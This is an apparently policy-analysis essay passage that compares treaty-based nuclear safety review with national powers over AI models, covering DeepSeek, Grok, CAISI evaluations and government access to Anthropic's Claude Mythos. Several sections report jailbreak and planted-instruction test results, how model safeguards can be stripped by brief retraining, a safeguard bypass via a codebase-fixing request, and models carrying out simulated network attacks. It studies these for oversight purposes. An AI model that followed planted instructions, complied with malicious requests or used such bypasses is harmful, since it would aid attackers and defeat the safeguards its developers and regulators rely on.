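The groups identified 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions, along with 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. These totals are hard to interpret because the groups judged countries differently. The parties had introduced checklists to make the groups more consistent in awarding praise, but they still noticed differences in methods and outcomes. A country's result depends partly on which group reviews it, and the public has little means of correcting for this. Only twelve national reports were on the IAEA's public website when the meeting opened. The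 rest were due to appear 90 days after the meeting closed, unless a country objected.

The parties' main concern about regulators was staffing, because employees are ageing and qualified successors are hard to recruit and keep. They agreed that stable funding was essential for solving this and for keeping regulators independent and able to plan ahead. The summary does not identify which regulators lack stable funding or mention the NRC, although this was the first review meeting since the changes of 2025. The United States had to report and answer questions, which the IRRS could not require because it reviews regulators only by invitation. The summary does not include the US group's view of the changes.

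The war in Ukraine showed how much the need for consensus can weaken a public report. Russian forces hold the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and Russia's national report claimed that it was now under Russian jurisdiction. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, that the occupation stopped Ukraine from meeting its duties under Articles 8 and 9, and that the meeting should reject Russia's reporting. Euratom and 26 EU states also condemned the claim in a statement that eleven more countries aligned themselves with (EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026). The summary, which Russia also had to accept, says that one party could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on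 the plant.

### What the parties think of it

GAO surveyed the parties in time for its 2010 report. It sent questionnaires to 64 and got 32 back. Those 32 operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors, and GAO found that they resembled the parties that did not reply in region, reactor numbers and length of membership. Nearly all said the treaty had been very or somewhat useful for safety, both at home and worldwide. One question asked how well peer review encourages certain qualities in national reports, and GAO published the full answers:

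| Quality in national reports | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither | Somewhat ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overview of the nuclear programme | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Admitting problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detailed account of safety measures | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Learning from earlier reports | 10 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
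| Enough technical detail to understand safety concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

With 32 respondents, each answer is worth about three percentage points, so small differences between the rows mean little. The respondents were also judging a process they took part in, and officials seldom tell an auditor that their own reports are evasive. The last row is therefore the most informative. Ten of the 32 did not call peer review effective at drawing out enough technical detail to understand a safety concern, and reviewers need that detail to catch problems such as Japan's lax rules on station blackout.

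Half the respondents said the treaty was less useful because it had no performance measures, which leaves no systematic way to tell whether a country is improving. More than three-quarters said a lack of resources had kept them from sending people to all the country group meetings, which run at the same time. About two-thirds opposed letting the public watch the meetings, though most wanted more public access to the results. Most of those surveyed or interviewed thought confidentiality was critical to the process. They may be right that officials admit more in private, but secrecy also removes the pressure that an embarrassing public finding would create.

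Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO in interviews that the treaty had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent and effective. US representatives said that after other parties asked questions about their 2008 report, they agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and the companies. This evidence comes from officials' own accounts, and the US example is only an agreement to discuss stricter limits.

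### The failed amendment

In December 2013, after Fukushima, Switzerland proposed strengthening the treaty with a new paragraph. It would require countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the site. The same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out improvements. Applying them to existing plants was the expensive part of the proposal. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* pointed out that more than half the world's reactors were at least 30 years old.

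At the review meeting in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The United States and Russia worked against it, according to eight European and American diplomats cited by Swissinfo. In elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*, one European diplomat summed up the opponents' case as "a matter of national sovereignty". Many governments also feared the cost of upgrading old plants.

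Another, better argument against the amendment was that the countries with the most old reactors could have stayed out even if Switzerland had won the vote. The treaty allows a conference to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of all parties, but the amendment takes effect only once three-quarters have ratified it, and then only for those that have. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the talks and now heads the IAEA, warned of a "two tiered" system.

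The parties decided to proceed by consensus, which in effect gave every opponent a veto. At their meeting in Vienna on 9 February 2015, they concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) includes its text. Under the declaration, new plants should meet an objective close to the Swiss one. Countries should regularly assess the safety of existing plants and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The principles are meant to guide the parties "as appropriate", and the declaration is a political commitment with no legal force.

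Bloomberg quoted Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved and that the resistance was mainly political. But in ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the outcome a success for nuclear safety worldwide and for Switzerland.

The declaration did enter the review process, as parties agreed to cover its principles in their national reports. Sweden's 2026 review has a section on them, but it contains only a short list of Swedish measures and the group's observation that the national report addresses compliance with the principles. The 2026 summary is equally brief and says that national reports confirmed "continued alignment". Neither document says whether any particular old reactor is safer as a result.

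### Compulsory review in the European Union

EU countries had by then written a similar objective into law. *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009), as amended in July 2014, requires them to aim to avoid large radioactive releases, and early releases that leave no time for emergency measures. The directive is also much more specific about regulators than Article 8. A regulator must not take instructions on its regulatory work from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It must have a dedicated budget and control over its spending, enough qualified staff, and procedures for conflicts of interest. It must also be able to publish safety information without another body's clearance, with exceptions for matters such as security.

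This directive requires each member state to invite foreign reviewers every ten years and to assess its own regulator and legal framework, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2014 revision. If a member state ignores a directive, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no equivalent.

The obligation is more about inviting a review than about what the review covers. The 2009 preamble says a member state should be free to choose which parts of its system the visitors examine, and describes their work as advice by peers rather than "control or judgement". Ten years is also a long gap between reviews, given how quickly the NRC's position changed in 2025.

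The 2014 revision added another kind of review, in which all the countries examine the same technical subject at once, every six years. The first, in 2017 and 2018, dealt with the ageing of reactors. According to the Council of the EU, every member state with a nuclear power plant or a sizeable research reactor took part, as did Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and their regulators drew up national action plans in response in 2019. The second review dealt with fire protection. Because reviewers can compare each country's rules with the others', it is harder for a country to hide an outdated rule.

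### How much depends on the treaty being binding

Diplomats often stress that the Convention on Nuclear Safety is legally binding, and the UK's 2026 statement opens with the point, but the attendance figures suggest that the legal duty is not what makes the system work. All 98 parties have the same duty to report and to attend, and breaking it has no consequences for any of them. In 2026, every party with a nuclear plant complied, while many without one did not. The duty cannot explain that difference, since it is the same for both groups. A much better explanation is that the parties with plants have a nuclear industry to protect and a regulator with the staff to write a long report.

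The duty has had even less influence on how parties behave between meetings. Despite Article 8, NISA stayed in the economy ministry until the Fukushima accident prompted its removal. In 2010 Russia was still running eleven Chernobyl-type reactors, which Western experts considered the most dangerous in service because of design flaws, including the lack of a containment structure. Russian regulators told GAO that they had made adequate upgrades. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia did close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, but only because the European Union made closure a condition of membership. The treaty provides no similar benefit that other states could withhold.

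A defender of binding rules could fairly reply that attendance matters a lot. Without the treaty, a government that had just weakened its regulator could stop attending. The duty to appear every three years makes that harder, because absence would be a visible breach that could damage the country's reputation in the industry. The duty also helps a regulator justify its requests to the finance ministry for staff. This seems right to me, though the benefit comes at least as much from a fixed date and informed questioners as from legal force.

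The duty also applies only to countries that have joined the convention. In 2010 Iran was the only country with a nuclear power programme that had not joined, and Russian officials told GAO that further help with the reactor at Bushehr might depend on Iran joining. The reactor started up the following year, and Iran was still not one of the convention's 98 parties in April 2026.

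## DeepSeek and Grok: what national authorities could stop

The Convention on Nuclear Safety lets governments question each other about how they regulate their reactors. An authority that objects to a foreign AI model has no such forum and must rely on national law. Italy and South Korea used theirs in early 2025 against the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. A year later, several governments acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people used it to make sexual images of real people. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, whereas xAI ran Grok's image tool as a hosted service, and this difference largely determined what the authorities could achieve.

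### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model it claimed could match a leading OpenAI model at a fraction of the cost. Anyone could download R1's weights under a permissive licence, or use a free chatbot through a website or phone app. The chatbot sent whatever users typed to servers in China, which worried data protection authorities.

Italy's authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante found that Italians could still use the website, and it rejected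 the argument because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it ordered the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation. Its announcement, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), calls their reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

The ban on DeepSeek was still in force a year later. The Garante had issued a similar order against OpenAI over ChatGPT in March 2023, but lifted it within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users keep their data out of training. The authority and the law were the same both times, so the different outcomes probably had more to do with the companies.

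South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got much more cooperation from DeepSeek. It had to email its first questions because the company had no representative in the country. On 31 January DeepSeek admitted that it had overlooked Korean law when it launched the service worldwide. On 15 February, at the commission's recommendation, DeepSeek withdrew its apps from the Korean app stores. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) noted that people who already had the app could keep using it. One market research firm had counted about 1.2 million smartphone users in late January. The commission could only advise existing users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

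The inspection found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. The commission estimated that this and other transfers abroad might have affected about 1.5 million people, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek stopped the transfers to Volcano on 10 April. It also added age checks, a Korean privacy policy and a way to keep prompts out of training, which European users still did not have in January 2026. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. However, Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted only part of the commission's recommendations.

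Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. The Korean commission had ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and was facing a dozen authorities at once, so some of what looked like defiance in Europe may have been disorganisation. Two countries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

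Neither authority's action affected R1's weights, which Italians and Koreans could still download and run on their own machines without sending anything to China. Running the model locally removed the authorities' main objection, which was to the handling of data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws... Resumption timing is undecided* reports that the head of the Korean commission even called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", provided that officials watched for security problems. Neither authority had ruled on the harm R1 could do if misused, and data protection law gave them little basis for doing so.

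### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where it answers users in public. In late December 2025 many users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. It found that 53 percent of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81 percent of these showed people presenting as women, Computer Weekly reported.

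X initially treated this as the users' responsibility. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes its warning in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. By 16 January X had said that the image tool would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this was illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection authority followed on 3 February.

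X therefore gave way less than two weeks after Ofcom's first contact and long before any regulator could have fined it. The blocks, the prospect of fines and the bad publicity came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

The promise also depended on each country's law, so a government that had not outlawed such images gained nothing from it. Even in Britain, where sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already illegal in mid-January, creating one became illegal only on 6 February.

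Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains a further limit on its powers. The act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. An image that Grok posted on X was visible to other users, so X had legal duties concerning it. If someone made the same image in private with the standalone Grok service, Ofcom could not investigate its creation, even if the image was illegal. It could only consider whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography. Ofcom had warned that such investigations typically take months, and it was still publishing updates on this one in October, including *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

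### Six points of control

An authority in a country that uses a foreign model can try to act at six points, from the developer's local office to altered copies of the model. The authority's control generally weakens from the first point to the last.

A local office gives an authority someone to question and assets to seize. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, and for months it ignored the GDPR's requirement that foreign companies appoint a representative there. On 21 May 2025 the Greek data protection authority ordered it to appoint one, and within a week DeepSeek had hired a Vienna firm as its representative. It probably helped that the order was narrow and easy to check. But a hired representative mainly receives letters, and the appointment did not settle DeepSeek's dispute with Berlin's data protection authority. That authority had asked DeepSeek on 6 May to comply with the GDPR or withdraw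 its app, and was still waiting in late June.

Collecting fines also depends on local assets. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and X has a business in Britain to protect. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety wrote that recovering money from foreign sites with no British assets can be "particularly challenging" (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

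The authorities achieved most with the hosted service. DeepSeek cut off the data transfers, and X promised to restrict the image tool. Both changes needed the developer's cooperation, which the Garante did not get. A developer can also limit a change to one country, and DeepSeek left its service unchanged for European users.

**App stores and networks.** An authority that cannot persuade the developer can turn to the companies that carry the service. In June 2025 the Berlin authority notified Apple and Google that DeepSeek's app was illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and urged them to consider removing it. The notices were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores. Christakis thinks Berlin's legal argument was also weak, because the GDPR's rules on transferring data abroad may not apply when a foreign company collects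 data directly from users. Even if the app were removed, people could still use the website, and some Huawei phones come with DeepSeek installed.

Blocking a website at the network level is more effective, but the law may make it slow. Ofcom has to ask a court for an order and show that the breach is continuing. A service can avoid an order by shutting out British users or going offline, then returning later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders in advance for such cases. Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days. But Ofcom's slower procedure protects freedom of expression as well as foreign companies, so faster powers do not necessarily make a regulator better.

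**Companies that deploy the model.** Governments have full legal power over organisations in their own countries. Australia told its departments to remove all DeepSeek products from their systems, and Belgium, the Netherlands and many American states imposed similar bans for government devices or staff. Private companies such as Toyota and Samsung also restricted its use. An authority could in principle forbid a bank or hospital to build on the model's weights, but it would have to know they were doing so. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track.

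No authority recalled the copies of R1 that users had already downloaded, and none could have. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release. This figure is weak evidence against the regulators, because it started from a low base and one user can download a model many times. It is also a worldwide total, so it does not show that the Italian ban failed in Italy. Microsoft's researchers estimated that DeepSeek's chatbot had a small share of the market in Europe and North America, but 43 percent in Russia and 56 percent in Belarus. American services face restrictions in both countries, so the contrast is not good evidence that Western regulators kept DeepSeek out.

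**Modified copies.** People can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result under another name. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Retraining can also remove a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this can be done in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and retraining on a few dozen examples falls far below that threshold. If an authority had persuaded DeepSeek to improve R1's safeguards, only people who chose to download the new version would have received the improvement.

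### Testing a model without permission

Publishing a model's weights weakens control over it but also lets foreign institutes test it without asking the developer. The US government's AI safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has done this repeatedly with Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of that model and of DeepSeek's latest one from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. The developers could not refuse, limit queries or watch the tests. Comparable tests of a closed model require its developer's cooperation, which became a diplomatic matter in the case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

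CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025, when it compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the results of testing the models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. When testers planted malicious instructions in material that the models handled while working as agents, the DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow them.

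The latest edition, CAISI (2026), covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the institute tested in April and reported on in May. It measures capability and cost but has no new figures on jailbreaking or hijacking, so the security results above describe older models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, two of which are not public, and chose them before seeing any results. These are some of the scores:

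| Benchmark | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
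| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Overall score | All nine benchmarks | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a statistical method developed for school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fits the capabilities and difficulties to all the results together and puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The gap of 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 therefore means that GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 14 times as high.

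CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with models only two months old. V4 does nearly as well as its rivals on familiar public tests and much worse on the two that are not public, so there are real scores to support both claims. The size of the lag also depends on CAISI giving the five fields equal weight. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on one of the mathematics tests and almost the same on the other two, so a user who cared mostly about mathematics would see a smaller gap.

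An obvious objection is that the tester, CAISI, works for a rival government. When CAISI published its first evaluation, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI says its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its choice of questions can also reflect its government's interests. The first evaluation measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its main findings include no similar measure for misleading narratives from the American government.

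Some evidence suggests that the measurements themselves are honest. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set up V4 correctly. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it had found the American model cheaper. A sceptical government can have its own institute download V4 and repeat the public tests.

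Another country's institute cannot repeat the tests that CAISI keeps private, and it may lack the resources to run the rest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research which found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries offer the chips that large models need. Other countries could rent machines abroad, but they would still need people who know how to run the tests. Every institute is allowed to test a model with public weights, but probably only a minority could make full use of that permission.

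Tests of the weights also leave out much of what worried the Italian and Korean regulators. CAISI warns that the developers' hosted versions may behave differently from the copies it tested on its own servers, particularly in tests of security and safeguards. No test of a downloaded copy would have revealed that DeepSeek was sending prompts to Volcano, which the Korean commission learned by questioning the company.

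An institute can sometimes test a model before the weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the institutes did not name the American models, which makes the comparison harder to check. The report gave companies a few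 days to prepare, but neither institute had the power to delay the release of the weights.

### Independence and reach

The Garante seems to have had the independence that Japan's old nuclear regulator, NISA, lacked. EU law requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, and the Garante acted against a very popular Chinese product within two days, as it had against an American one in 2023. Nobody has suggested that a minister or a company held it back. But the people who could carry out its order were in Hangzhou and Beijing and denied that its law applied to them. NISA, by contrast, could give TEPCO orders but was too close to the industry to use that power.

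A regulator may therefore be fully independent and still lack reach, the ability to make its decisions take effect on whoever controls the technology. Nuclear reviewers can largely assume that a regulator has reach, but reviewers of an AI regulator could not. Better laws would help in some cases. Parliament, for example, could close the gap over standalone Grok or give Ofcom the faster orders it wants. But only China, as DeepSeek's home state, could have ordered the company not to publish R1's weights, so the rest of the world depended on a Chinese regulator's judgement on that question.

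## Claude Mythos and which governments were allowed to test it

Claude Mythos is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, keeps the weights and decides who may use them, so foreign institutes cannot download the model and test it as CAISI tested DeepSeek's models. During 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested most versions of Mythos, some of them before release, while the EU's authorities waited five months for lasting access. In June the US government barred both AISI and the EU's authorities from the newest version for eighteen days.

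### What the UK institute found in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but judged it too dangerous to release publicly. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could find them. Twelve US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, formed the core of the programme, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Another 40 organisations, which Anthropic did not name, had access too. AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, also had access. It has no legal power to demand a model and tests what developers agree to share.

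AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published on 13 April, describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden "flag". The challenges range from ones a non-expert could manage to expert level. On the harder ones, AISI averaged each model's results over five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

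These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving as it neared the token limit, so an attacker with more money would probably have got further.

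The simulated network was an easy target, however, with no defenders and little defensive software. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to them, and said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes an AISI update from a month later, which reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

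Officials in Brussels or Berlin could read all these figures, but they could not repeat the tests or check for abilities AISI had not tested, such as breaking into a well-defended bank or electricity grid. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. If they were right, the restrictions on Mythos made less sense, but a government without access had to rely on other people's results to judge.

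A tester with early access can also change the product. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with unpublished configurations and internal security information. Their findings led it to alter its defences. A regulator that first learns of a weakness from a blog post has missed the chance to influence the product before release, and can do little more than tell its country's hospitals and banks to install updates.

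### Why EU authorities had to wait

In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. It had learned something about how the model worked from those talks but had not been able to test it. Anthropic treated Britain very differently, even outside government. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). By 11 May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access.

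Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos because misuse could make large cyberattacks more likely, so defenders should have it first. This is a good reason to keep the model from the public, but a poor one for refusing a government's cybersecurity agency, which is a defender. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, warning that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to this power.

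Restricting a model also gives only temporary protection. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that a company's restraint works only until open-weight models catch up, which it expects to take about six months. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, just before its weights were due out, and it completed a similar attack in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April. The agencies that could not study Mythos in the spring therefore lost much of the time they had to prepare.

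Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that another reason for excluding the EU was that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with as little risk of leaks and as little bureaucracy as possible. He called the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, an "unknown quantity" compared with AISI. AISI had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical staff, had tested at least 16 models, and could pay above normal civil service rates. The AI Office had over 125 staff, but it had struggled to hire specialists on rigid EU pay scales and had left senior posts empty. Its own officials reportedly thought it was understaffed. Law's argument applies less well to the BSI, an established national security agency that should be able to protect confidential information.

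*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that AI companies are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI cannot fine a developer or order it to change anything, so a company risks much less by letting it in. Voluntary access therefore makes it harder for bodies with enforcement powers to get evidence than for bodies without them. Laura Caroli, who worked on the drafting of the EU AI Act, said the EU had no hold over Mythos that spring because Anthropic had not put it on the European market, and the office could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August in any case.

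Before Washington issued any formal order, the White House was already opposing wider access to Mythos on security grounds, according to Schaefer. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, replied that Europe could not call itself autonomous if Washington "decides which AI models we are allowed to see". In May it was hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the White House and how much to Anthropic, since each had its own reasons for keeping the group small.

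News emerged on 11 May that OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The offer was part of a plan that also covered European governments and businesses and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer was good publicity at Anthropic's expense, and LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors presenting themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. But the offer also weakened the claim that a model of this kind was too dangerous to share with Brussels. It suggests that Anthropic had some choice about sharing its model, because both companies were subject to the same American law.

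Some European officials thought the dispute was getting too much attention. Hans de Vries, a former board member of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told members of the European Parliament that companies were already using less capable models to find and patch flaws. Despina Spanou of the Commission said the discussion was not only about Mythos and that Europe had to get the basics of security right. Focusing on the basics is sound advice for a hospital's IT department, but it helps a regulator less, because a regulator has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough and cannot do that by patching software.

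### The American directive of June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit powerful models to the government for safety testing 30 days before general release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it. RUSI points out that the order is formally voluntary and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. Also on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would widen access to Mythos. After weeks of negotiation it offered the EU access as well, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

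A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, was the same model with some of those safeguards removed. AISI, the US government and private firms had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

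Anthropic received the US Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. The order used export control law to bar all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to switch off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Online services usually collect a customer's email address and perhaps their country, but seldom their citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

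The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the method had exposed only minor, already known weaknesses, which other models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted this to happen through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence. AISI had tested the same safeguards, so it was unusually well placed to judge, but the directive's wording excluded its British staff too.

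The order, a single letter from the developer's home state, took a model offline everywhere on the same day. Italy's data protection authority had no such reach against DeepSeek. The EU lost the access it had been offered only days before. The order was a reasonable step if the government really believed that hostile states could get past the safeguards, since a cautious regulator ought to order a pause while the company fixes them. But other governments could not tell whether the decision rested on good technical work, on the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models, or on both.

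The United States lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Anthropic said that it could give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made the decision after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, among other commitments. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The dispute left the American authorities with better access to Anthropic's models and more influence over access abroad. Anthropic promised designated US government partners more early access to its models, and it was to work out with Washington which international partners could have Mythos 5 (Thomas, Freifeld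 and Seetharaman, Reuters).

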